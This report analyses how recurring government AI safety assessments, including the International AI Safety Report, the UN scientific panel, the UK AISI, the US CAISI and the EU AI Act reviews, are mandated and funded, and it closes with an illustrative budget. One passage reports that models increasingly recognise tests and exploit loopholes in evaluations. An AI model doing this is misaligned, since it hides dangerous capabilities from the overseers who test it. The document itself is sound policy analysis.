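# How recurring government AI safety assessments are funded and mandated

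## Which AI safety assessments exist, and who pays for them

A recurring government AI safety assessment is a report that a government or an international body produces at set intervals on what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well developers and authorities manage those risks. Such assessments date from November 2023, when the governments attending the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England called for a shared body of evidence about advanced AI. Since then the United Nations has set up a scientific panel, the UK and the US have built testing offices, and the European Union has written periodic reviews into its AI law. Several of these arrangements still lack a legal basis or a timetable.

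### What counts as a recurring assessment

Governments also test individual models. In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is a small office within NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Such an evaluation covers one product and loses most of its relevance when the next version comes out. A recurring assessment covers the whole field and returns to the same questions, so readers can compare each edition with the last.

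A one-off inquiry may also cover the whole field, but only once. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and recommend a federal response, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its charter allows for an extension, which would lengthen the inquiry but wouldn't oblige anyone to repeat it two years later.

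### Synthesis and testing

For the budget, a great deal depends on whether the people who write the report also have to produce the evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report*, the series that came out of the Bletchley summit, synthesises existing research. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) ran no tests of their own. The writing team has over 30 members, and more than 100 experts contributed, including a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The secretariat (the paid staff who organise authors, reviews and publication) has 14 named members, nine at the UK's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. A synthesis mostly takes people's time, since it requires neither a computing cluster nor an agreement with a company for early access to a model.

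The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it receives £66 million per financial year. It employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, and companies let it test leading models before release. The £66 million funds the whole institute, including its research on safeguards and its grants. It is harder to estimate what AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on the institute's own test results, would cost to produce if the institute did not already exist.

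Part of the expense is replacing tests that models can already solve. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called "Zero Energy", the hardest cyberattack test it had made. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI called its findings a floor on what the models can do. Once a model passes a test at the first attempt, that test cannot measure how much better the next model is, so an assessment needs funding for new tests as well as new runs if its next edition is to have comparable results.

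Each run also takes more work to interpret than it used to. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps without human prompting), said earlier methods looked only at the final answer. An evaluator who does not read every step can miss a serious mistake on the way to a correct-looking result, he told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

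That last difficulty also affects the synthesis, which is cheap partly because someone else has already paid for the evidence. If the testing offices shrink or stop publishing, there is less evidence to review. A government that chooses a synthesis therefore still relies on someone to fund the testing.

### The vocabulary of mandates and budgets

A mandate is the legal or political instruction that specifies who must produce the assessment, how often and for whom. It can be a statute, a resolution, a minister's decision or a line in a summit declaration, and it does not have to include funding.

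The United States formally separates authorizing a programme from funding it. An authorization is a law that permits a programme and may name a spending level, but does not provide the money. An appropriation is the law that provides the money, usually for one year. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft bill, grants sums from the Treasury "for the fiscal year ending September 30, 2027". Congress can also make money available for longer. In the same draft, $102 million of the $590 million for the International Trade Administration stays available for a further year.

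CAISI can spend only what is appropriated, which can be far less than the amounts in budget requests and authorization bills. The administration requested $28 million for fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). A House bill would authorize $20 million a year, while the fiscal 2026 appropriation was up to $10 million (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

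The budget years also overlap. In the timetable that Gates and Szakal presented in June 2026, NIST was working under its 2026 appropriation while Congress considered 2027 and officials began work on 2028. An assessment published every four years depends on about four separate appropriations between editions, and a new administration may take office in that time.

When Congress does not pass its appropriations bills in time, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends funding, usually at the old rate, until a full appropriation passes. This has become common. The House cleared the stopgap for fiscal 2027 on 1 September 2026, a month before the fiscal year began (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). It holds most spending at 2026 levels until 11 December. By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve regular bills and the Senate none,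 according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

The White House budget office has since sent Congress a list of "anomalies", or exceptions to last year's funding rates, for another stopgap (a continuing resolution) that would run to 31 March. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes this as a sign of where appropriations are heading. An existing programme can continue unchanged under a continuing resolution. Because stopgaps usually bar new activities, a programme that Congress means to start or enlarge generally has to wait unless it is on the list of anomalies.

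The British process is looser. The Treasury sets departments' spending plans for several years at a time in a spending review, Parliament approves the money each year, and a department then decides how much to give a body such as AISI.

International bodies are funded by assessed and voluntary contributions. Member states owe assessed contributions under an agreed scale, which is how the UN's regular budget is funded. Voluntary contributions are payments that a state or donor chooses to make and can stop. Both kinds can go into a pooled fund, a single account that pays for the assessment. Some contributors give in kind, providing staff, expert time, computing or model access instead of money, as AI companies do when they give AISI early access to their models.

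Agencies within one government often share a task without a common account. One of them, the host agency, employs the secretariat or holds its contract on behalf of the others. A budget crosscut adds up what each agency reports spending on the subject, but it provides no money.

### The arrangements in December 2026

| Assessment | Producer | Legal basis | Interval | Payer | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
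| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers under Yoshua Bengio; secretariat at AISI and Mila | No statute or treaty; political mandate from the 2023 Bletchley summit | About yearly so far | UK government as host; Mila supplies some secretariat staff | Second edition, February 2026 |
| Reports of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts on three-year terms | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Yearly | United Nations | Preliminary report, July 2026; fuller report planned for 2027 |
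| Frontier AI Trends Report | AISI | No statute; AISI is part of a government department | None fixed in law | UK government, through the department | First edition, December 2025 |
| CAISI assessments | CAISI, within NIST | Decision of the Commerce Secretary; a bill to codify the center cleared a House committee in June 2026 | None | US government, by annual appropriation | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 |
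| EU AI Act reviews | European Commission | Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024 | Yearly for the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses; every four years for the Act as a whole | EU budget | First full evaluation due by August 2029 |

Only some of these meet the definition of a recurring assessment, most clearly the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A General Assembly resolution backs the panel, which must report every year on AI's capabilities, risks and impacts, according to *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA* in the Canadian newspaper L'Express. A Reuters account in The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, called the panel's preliminary report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI, but that is true only if one excludes the Bletchley series, whose first edition came out in January 2025.

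The two also overlap in leadership, since Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's work. It is unclear whether governments will keep supporting both syntheses. Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific freedom, and that they lose authority and decline when the two fall out of balance.

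AISI's trends report has had only one edition so far. On 30 November 2026, the web page with de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still linked to the report under its plain title, with no sign of a second edition. No law requires the institute to write another. The UK government also backs the *International AI Safety Report*, so a change of priorities in one British department could affect two of the five arrangements in the table.

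CAISI, which has no statute behind it, is furthest from the definition. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary changed its name and purpose by announcement, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most documents about it use the older acronym. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include assessing American and foreign systems and the state of international competition, but sets no interval for these assessments. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Members of Congress had been asking about the lack of publications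 since August, but they had no statutory deadline to cite.

The bill that would put the center into law passed the House Science Committee unanimously. Roll Call reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was also working with Lori Trahan on a broader AI framework that would do the same. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill she wrote with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. Both efforts have little time left, because a new Congress convenes in January and bills that the old one has not passed lapse.

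The EU has the firmest legal basis in the table, with a statute, a named producer and dates. But the Commission's task is to judge whether the law is still suitable, which it can do without a full account of AI systems' capabilities.

### The climate comparison

No AI assessment is old enough to show what happens over several changes of government, but the US National Climate Assessment is. Congress mandated it in the Global Change Research Act of 1990, which requires a report at least every four years. Many federal agencies produce it together, so they have to split the cost as well as secure the funding, and it has at times lost support while the law remained in force. Because it synthesises evidence that other programmes pay for, it is a better guide to mandates and shared budgets than to the cost of testing.

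Someone designing an AI assessment has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What legal form should the mandate take, how often must the report appear, and what must its producers do?
2. What will an edition cost, as a synthesis or with its own tests?
3. If several agencies share the work, whose budgets pay, and which agency employs the secretariat?
4. What happens if the mandate stays in force and the money or the staff go?
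5. Can one government pay for an international report without the others coming to see it as that government's own?
6. If many countries pay, do they owe their shares or choose them?
7. Should AI developers be charged, and on what terms can the producers accept computing, staff time or model access from them?
8. What has kept older assessments going, and how much of it carries over to AI?

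## Writing the mandate: legal form, interval and duties

The legal form of a mandate determines who can end the assessment and how quickly. Its wording matters as much, because a law can stay in force for years without requiring the agency to publish anything.

### Who can end a mandate, and how fast

A statute takes the longest to undo. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass a repeal and the President must sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can repeal an Act within months, so a statute protects a mandate less in Britain than in the United States. An EU regulation can be changed only if the Commission proposes an amendment and both the European Parliament and the Council (where the member governments sit) agree to it.

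An executive order lasts only as long as the current President wants it to. President Trump rescinded 78 of his predecessor's orders and memoranda on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

A ministerial commission is even easier to end because there may be no legal instrument to revoke. An announcement can be enough, as it was when CAISI's name and purpose changed. A British minister could stop AISI's trends report by not asking for a second edition.

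No single government can cancel an international resolution. The General Assembly would have to adopt another resolution to abolish the UN's scientific panel on AI, although any member state can decline to help the panel. The Bletchley summit's declaration has no procedure for ending the *International AI Safety Report*, which continues as long as a host is willing to pay for it.

Congress has also ended statutory reports in bulk. The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 repealed or altered some reports by name, while section 3003 ended the legal duty to submit nearly all the recurring reports on a list that the Clerk of the House had compiled in 1993. This was due to take effect in December 1999, four years after enactment, but Congress later moved the date to May 2000. Members did not have to weigh each report, because a report lost its mandate unless the 1995 Act exempted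 it or someone persuaded Congress to pass a new law for it. The list is too old to affect any AI assessment, but another Congress could use the same method, and a report that no committee reads would have nobody to ask for an exemption.

### Executive Order 14110's sector assessments

The US government has already tried a yearly assessment of AI risk across many agencies, under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.3 (Federal Register, 2023) required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and finance, to assess how AI could make those systems more vulnerable to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The agencies had 90 days to produce the first assessment and had to repeat it at least once a year. They were to coordinate with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and send the results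 to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The order only "encouraged" independent regulators to contribute, whereas a statute could have required them to.

The agencies met the deadline. In January 2024, nine of them submitted 17 assessments to the Department of Homeland Security, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, then compared the assessments with six activities drawn from federal guidance. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that none of the 17 covered all six. Every assessment listed ways in which its sector used AI or might use it, and 16 proposed ways to reduce the risks. But only one estimated how likely any threat was, and none measured the level of risk, which requires estimating both the likelihood and the scale of the harm. Ten did not connect their proposed measures to particular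 risks.

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they lacked data on a technology whose uses kept changing. GAO also blamed the department's guidance. The department sent its template partway through the 90 days and did not ask agencies to give likelihoods or levels of risk, or to match each measure to a risk. Since the order set no standard for a competent assessment, most agencies followed the template and left out the same information.

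The first round was still useful because CISA analysed the assessments together, and the department used that analysis in the safety guidelines it issued to infrastructure operators in April 2024. CISA then held workshops and sent out a better template in August, asking agencies to match measures to specific uses of AI and to put percentages or rankings on risks. The template still did not fully cover likelihood. The department agreed with GAO's criticism and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025. The second round of assessments was due at the end of January, so the complete method would have reached the agencies only in time for the third.

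President Trump revoked the order less than two weeks before the second round was due. The revocation takes up one line of his Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025). The same order also directed two White House officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate.

The department has not acted on GAO's recommendation since. According to a status note on the web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the department attributes the delay to an executive order of March 2025, which began a review of federal infrastructure policy and paused the memorandum under which the sector agencies work. The department says no sector risk assessment of any kind can go ahead until that review is over. As of July 2026, it expected to carry out the recommendation by 31 March 2027, two years after the date it had first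 given for the guidance. The note does not mention a second round of AI assessments.

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2021, which was in force all this time, requires the sector agencies to assess risks to their sectors, as GAO points out. But that duty is general and sets no deadline for reporting on AI, so the department could suspend the work without breaching a statutory deadline. Putting the yearly assessment into law would have helped only if the law had also set a date.

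If the assessments resume, their focus may change. Executive Order 14409, a newer order on advanced AI, concentrates on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats.

### The clauses a durable mandate needs

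The mandate should make one official responsible for the report, even when many agencies contribute. If a group is responsible, each agency can wait for another to begin. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as codified, assigns the duty to the Secretary of Homeland Security, working with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must coordinate with sixteen listed groups of officials, including the head of the US Agency for International Development, which the administration dismantled in 2025. Because the Secretary is responsible for the report, the loss of a contributor does not remove the obligation.

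An interval needs a first due date, preferably a calendar date. Two bills that would write CAISI into law instead tie the due date to the President's budget request. One is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a complete replacement text for the bill that the committee approved in June. The other is the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), whose text Representative Ted Lieu has posted. Both require a report within 90 days of the request, starting with the request for fiscal 2027. The administration had made that request by June 2026, so the first deadline passed before either bill could become law. In later years, a late budget request would also delay the report.

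The recipient should be someone outside the producer's chain of command who can complain if the report doesn't arrive. The sector assessments under Executive Order 14110 went to a cabinet secretary, and the President could both dismiss the secretary and revoke the order. Congressional committees named as recipients can hold hearings and question officials about a missing report. They are also likely to defend the report if Congress tries to terminate reports in bulk again.

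A mandate should define its scope by the questions every edition must answer. Under Lieu's bill, the yearly report covers only the center's budget, goals and priorities, and the metrics for judging its work, so the center could comply every year without telling Congress anything about what AI systems can do. A mandate can also be too detailed, because a list of today's model types or tests soon goes out of date.

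Rules on choosing authors and outside review limit how far an agency's leadership can shape the findings. Without them, a minister can appoint agreeable authors, or officials can leave out the same thing year after year without anyone noticing. GAO's audit of the sector assessments served as an outside review, but GAO began it on its own authority because the executive order did not provide for one. A mandate can require a call for nominations, declarations of interest and a review by people who did not write the report, with the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies made public.

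A publication clause lets people outside government see whether the report exists. The House substitute allows but does not require the center's director to publish its evaluations, and the director needs a company's consent to release information it supplied. The center, which has already stopped publishing its research, would therefore decide whether to publish. A stronger clause would require a public version within a fixed number of days after delivery, with secret or commercially sensitive material in a separate annex.

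The funding clause is the hardest to write because an authorization doesn't guarantee money. Naming a sum at least gives the producer a figure to cite in budget talks. The catastrophic risk law specifies no sum for its report, although it calls on the Secretary to explain what additional resources would improve the assessment. Lieu's bill makes the center's existence "subject to the availability of appropriations". If Congress provided no money, the director of NIST could lawfully decline to set up the center, which would leave little to report on.

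Most mandates have no remedy for lateness. Courts can sometimes order an overdue report, as happened with the National Climate Assessment, but litigation is slow. Section 56 of the UK's Climate Change Act 2008 has a simpler remedy. It requires the government to report to Parliament on the risks of climate change at least every five years. A minister can still take longer, but has to publish the reasons and a new date.

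A sunset clause ends the mandate on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It can win votes from members who dislike permanent programmes, and it makes the legislature reconsider whether the report is useful. But a divided legislature may let a useful report lapse without ever deciding to end it. Without end dates, however, duties accumulate until someone proposes to end them together, as in 1995. A compulsory review every five or six years, with the report continuing unless the legislature votes to stop it, is safer than automatic expiry.

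### How seven texts compare

The next two tables apply these clauses to three laws in force in the US, the UK and California, one EU regulation and three bills before the US Congress. The bills are the House substitute, Lieu's bill and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. California's SB 53, signed the same month, regulates the developers of the most advanced models. The EU entry describes the AI Act in the form adopted in 2024.

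| Text | Who reports | Interval and first date | Recipient | Subject | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, with FEMA | Every ten years; first due 23 December 2023 | Four congressional committees | Catastrophic and existential risks, including those from emerging technologies | In force |
| House substitute for H.R. 9363 | Commerce Secretary | Yearly, 90 days after the President's budget, from fiscal 2027 | One House and one Senate committee | The center's work, foreign competition, staffing and emerging AI capabilities | Committee approved the bill in June; lapses in January unless enacted |
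| Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act | Director of NIST | Same as the House substitute | Same two committees | The center's budget, goals and metrics | Text dated April, bill number blank; lapses in January unless enacted |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary | Plan within 360 days of enactment, then yearly updates | Congress | Federal oversight of advanced AI, based on test results | Introduced September 2025; lapses in January unless enacted |
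| EU AI Act, Article 112 | European Commission | Yearly for the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses; every four years for the Act, first by 2 August 2029 | European Parliament and Council | Whether the law needs changing | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Legislature and Governor | Safety incidents reported to the state | In force since January 2026 |
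| UK Climate Change Act, section 56 | Secretary of State | No more than five years after the previous report; first due January 2012 | Parliament | Risks to the UK from climate change | In force; next report due January 2027 |

| Text | Outside advice or review | Publication | Money | Remedy if late | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Consultation with experts | Not required | None named | None | None |
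| House substitute for H.R. 9363 | NIST's internal review of publications | Optional for evaluations | Authorization, 2027 to 2032 | None | Five years after enactment |
| Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act | Scientific integrity rules, with a channel for complaints | Not required | Authorization, 2027 only | None | Six years after enactment |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Third-party testing of models | Not required | None named | None for the report | Seven years after enactment, unless Congress renews it |
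| EU AI Act, Article 112 | Commission must consider the findings of other EU bodies | Required for the four-yearly report | None named | Action before the EU courts | None for the four-yearly report |
| California's SB 53 | None | Anonymous, combined data only | None named | None for the state's report | None |
| UK Climate Change Act, section 56 | Minister must consider the Climate Change Committee's advice | Report goes before Parliament | None named | Minister must publish reasons and a new date | None |

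None of the AI texts combines independent authors, compulsory publication and a published explanation for lateness. The UK climate law comes closest to doing so, and governments have kept to its schedule, with reports in 2012, 2017 and 2022.

The catastrophic risk law is the only US statute in the tables that has already led to a broad published study covering AI. The law's text does not mention AI by name but refers to threats from "emerging technologies". The department's science directorate and FEMA asked a RAND-run research centre to help meet the duty, according to the abstract of the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center's *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) analysed AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced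 the study on 31 October 2024, ten months after the department's own report to Congress was due. The law does not require publication, so this date may not be when the committees received anything.

The law sets stricter content requirements than either CAISI bill. Each report must estimate the likelihood and consequences of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, explain the uncertainties and forecast whether the danger will grow over the next 10 years. The kind of inventory that GAO found in the sector assessments would not meet those requirements. The law's weak point is the interval, since the next report is not due until December 2033.

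The House substitute could support a useful yearly assessment. It requires the Commerce Secretary to describe new capabilities that AI systems have, or might plausibly gain in the coming years, that could affect national or economic security. It also calls for a comparison of American systems with those of foreign adversaries. A committee that read several of these reports in order could follow changes in both the technology and the government's understanding of it, though other readers might not see any of the reports.

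The Hawley-Blumenthal bill relies much more on compulsion. It would require developers to put advanced systems through an Energy Department testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying. That would give the department evidence that a voluntary programme might never obtain. However, the department's yearly document to Congress would be a plan for regulation, so its account of the evidence would be tied to the case for the department's own proposals.

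SB 53, like New York's RAISE Act, places most of its duties on developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's yearly report combines the incident data without identifying the companies. This report can be used as evidence in a safety assessment, but it isn't an assessment itself because it can't cover dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

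If the Commission misses a review required by Article 112, EU governments and institutions can sue it for failing to act, a remedy that the American texts lack. Sweden won such a case in 2015 after the Commission missed a deadline in a law on biocides. But a court can only make the Commission deliver the review that Article 112 describes, which does not have to include an account of AI capabilities.

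### Choosing the interval

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a 91-fold rise in 32 months, or about fivefold a year. METR later cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, which barely changes the yearly rate.

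Under a four-year cycle, an assessment written just after GPT-4's release would still have been the current edition when Claude Opus 4.5 appeared. If the horizon kept growing at the same rate for a full four years, it would increase several hundredfold between editions. At that rate, a chapter on capabilities can become misleading long before the next edition is due. The measure covers only certain kinds of task, many of them in software, so it does not show that every risk grows that fast.

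A yearly schedule is hard mainly on the writing team, which has to begin each edition almost as soon as it has published the last. The second *International AI Safety Report*, for example, appeared about a year after the first. With, say, four months for outside review and revision and one for final production, the team would have seven months to gather evidence and write. If the schedule slips, the review is the easiest part to shorten, although it is also the part that catches errors. The 90-day sector assessments suggest that a tight deadline can weaken the work, even if poor guidance was partly to blame.

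Shorter updates can relieve some of the pressure. The *International AI Safety Report* had two between its first and second editions, in October and November 2025, on selected topics. An update can cover new capabilities and recent incidents without revising every chapter, and a smaller group can write it. But readers may give it the same weight as the full report, so it needs a stated scope and at least a brief outside review.

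For a national assessment, the best compromise seems to be a full report every two years with a short update in between. A synthesis with a large paid staff could manage a full report every year, which the UN's panel has to produce. The mandate should set a maximum interval and let the producer publish sooner after a major development. Different parts of a mandate can run on different schedules, as under Article 112. No AI assessment has run long enough to show whether good authors will keep coming back for a yearly report.

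### What to leave out of the statute

A good argument for keeping an assessment out of statute is that the government can set it up and change it quickly. The British government set up the taskforce that became AISI in 2023 without waiting for an Act of Parliament, and it has since changed the institute's name and emphasis without new legislation. The institute can drop a test that has become too easy for models and move its staff to another risk within weeks, whereas a law passed in 2023 might have tied it to that year's concerns.

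The catastrophic risk law shows how badly timed a fixed rule can be. It became law on 23 December 2022, little more than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and set a ten-year interval just as the pace of AI development was becoming widely apparent. The Secretary can update the work sooner, but the law does not require it. In a non-statutory programme, a minister could correct a bad interval with a single decision.

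Companies may also cooperate more readily with a body that has no power over them. A statute can protect this voluntary cooperation, but only if it includes a provision to do so. Both CAISI bills bar government agencies from using what a company shares with the center to regulate that company.

The weakness of the informal route is that a minister who wants less scrutiny can use the same freedom. CAISI, for example, could stop publishing without breaking any law. The best answer is for the statute to fix the producer, the maximum interval, the recipient and the duty to publish, because a reluctant government would weaken those first. The producer can still choose the tests, the definitions of advanced systems and the chapter plan, but should have to publish any changes and the reasons for them. The House substitute does something similar with definitions. It gives the center's director 180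 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, and lets the director revise it later without going back to Congress.

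## Estimating what an assessment costs

If a mandate requires outside review, a public version and an update between editions, the producer has to pay for them. Itemised budgets for the AI assessments are hard to find, so the US climate programme is a better starting point. Auditors recorded the budget and staffing of the office that organised its National Climate Assessment.

### What the US coordination office cost

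The US Global Change Research Program covers 15 federal agencies and departments, and its National Coordination Office served as the secretariat. The office had a budget of $8.1 million in fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), which takes the figure from GAO's *Federal Research and Development* (2022). In August 2022 it had 25 contractors and three federal employees on loan from their own agencies.

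The contractors worked for ICF, a consulting firm, under a NASA contract that TAG24's *Trump slashes funding and staff for vital climate report* put at about $33 million over five years. That roughly matches the $33,870,622 NASA announced in 2021, but NASA's total was a maximum. It included $25,870,622 for the core contract and up to $8 million for extra tasks that NASA could order as needed. NASA had committed to only one year, with options for four more.

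The full amount averages $6.8 million a year. An earlier ICF contract, which NASA valued at approximately $30 million over five years, averaged about $6 million a year. Both averages are well below the $8.1 million that the office had in 2020, so a budget based on the contract value alone will be too low. Some costs may not appear in either figure, such as the office space that NASA supplied under the earlier contract.

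Besides producing the assessment, the office supported 17 interagency groups, a ten-year research plan updated every three years, and an annual report to Congress. It also handled US nominations to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The producer of an AI synthesis would not need to do all of this.

However, a separate unit at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) did much of the production work. *Technical Support for the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, from the North Carolina climate institute NCICS, reports that the unit edited more than 40 chapters and appendices over several rounds, met authors more than 200 times, mostly about figures, and built the website. The coordination office's budget probably didn't cover that unit. An AI assessment would therefore save on coordination but have to pay for production,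 and it is unclear which amount is larger.

### An illustrative budget of $10 million

The October 2026 index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) is 30.8% above the average of the bureau's monthly figures for fiscal 2020. Adjusting for this inflation raises $8.1 million to $10.6 million. The budget below rounds this down to $10 million because the $8.1 million figure is too rough a starting point to justify more digits.

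The budget is for a US synthesis with no testing of its own, published in full every two years with a short update in between. Every quantity and unit price in the budget is an assumption. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Line | Drafting year | Publication year | Yearly average | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 staff at $250,000 each, including benefits and overheads |
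| Meetings and travel | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Two meetings a year, 100 people, $4,000 a head |
| Review | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | Three commissioned reviews at $100,000 in the drafting year; five in the publication year, plus a $1 million review committee |
| Editing and publication | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 | Three editors and designers at $200,000, rising to ten; $100,000, rising to $300,000, for web and translation |
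| Data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Two staff at $250,000; $500,000 for licences, surveys and forecasts |
| Paid expert time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Eight lead writers, 100 days a year each, at $1,000 a day |
| Reserve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% of the average budget |
| **Total** | **8.6** | **11.4** | **10.0** | |

The secretariat is the largest cost and recurs every year, because its staff recruit authors, arrange meetings and keep the timetable even when no report is due soon. The rate of $250,000 per staff member per year is based on the NASA contract, whose full value is about $271,000 a year for each of the 25 contractors. That figure covers the firm's overheads and fee as well as salaries. Reducing the staff from 18 to 14, the number on the second *International AI Safety Report*, would save $1 million a year, although the UK institute and Mila may also have provided help and office space that a new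 body would have to buy.

Data costs also continue between editions, because a time series of incidents or survey answers loses much of its value if collection stops for a year. Bengio and colleagues used new scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute. A producer without such partners would have to commission this work.

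Review is expensive mainly because it has several stages. Federal agencies, outside experts, the public and a committee of the National Academies all reviewed drafts of the National Climate Assessment. An American AI assessment would probably need formal peer review as well. The White House budget office applies stricter rules to "highly influential" assessments, which include any that are novel, controversial or of significant interest to several agencies (NCICS, *Implementation of Federal Guidelines and Best Practices for Highly Influential Scientific Assessments*, 2024). When the British government commissioned a small outside review of AISI's methods for assessing risk, it considered offers of about £64,000, according to Find a Tender, the UK procurement site. The budget allows somewhat more than that for each review, and far more for a committee that has to read the whole report.

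Answering the reviewers also takes time. If 100 reviewers send 50 comments each, and each comment takes 15 minutes to log, consider and answer, the work takes 1,250 hours, or about 156 working days. For the second *International AI Safety Report*, the draft's reviewers included 18 companies, about 30 civil society groups, the expert panel and the senior advisers.

Spending on review and editing peaks near publication, making the second year $2.8 million more expensive than the first. This is awkward for a programme funded by yearly appropriations. If Congress provided $8.6 million for the drafting year and then passed a continuing resolution at the same rate, the producer would run short of money just as the editing bills arrived. It would be safer to request $10 million every year, with permission to carry $1.4 million over from the first year to the second.

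NASA's contract handled uneven work through orders for extra tasks. *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Award*, a page on the tracking site Federal Compass, shows eight of these orders, worth about $2.4 million in 2022, $2.6 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024. This fits a peak in work around the publication of the fifth National Climate Assessment in November 2023. But the site does not list what each order bought, and the largest, for $1.9 million, dates from two days after the release.

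### The price of unpaid expert time

The $10 million pays eight lead writers but no one else who contributes text. This follows the practice in climate assessments. NOAA's *Availability for Public Comment on NCA6 Draft Prospectus* (2024) sought volunteer authors for the sixth National Climate Assessment and ruled out any payment. The government expected to cover travel to meetings but did not guarantee it. It offered authors professional contacts, visibility and a formal acknowledgement.

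More than 400 authors and contributors worked on the fifth assessment, according to NCICS, while the second *International AI Safety Report* drew on more than 100 experts. The next table prices 20 days of each person's work at $1,000 a day, roughly the daily cost of someone whose salary and overheads total $220,000 a year. It keeps the rest of the budget at $10 million.

| People | Cost per edition | Yearly total, edition every year | Yearly total, every two years | Yearly total, every four years |
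|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 million | $12 million | $11 million | $10.5 million |
| 400 | $8 million | $18 million | $14 million | $12 million |

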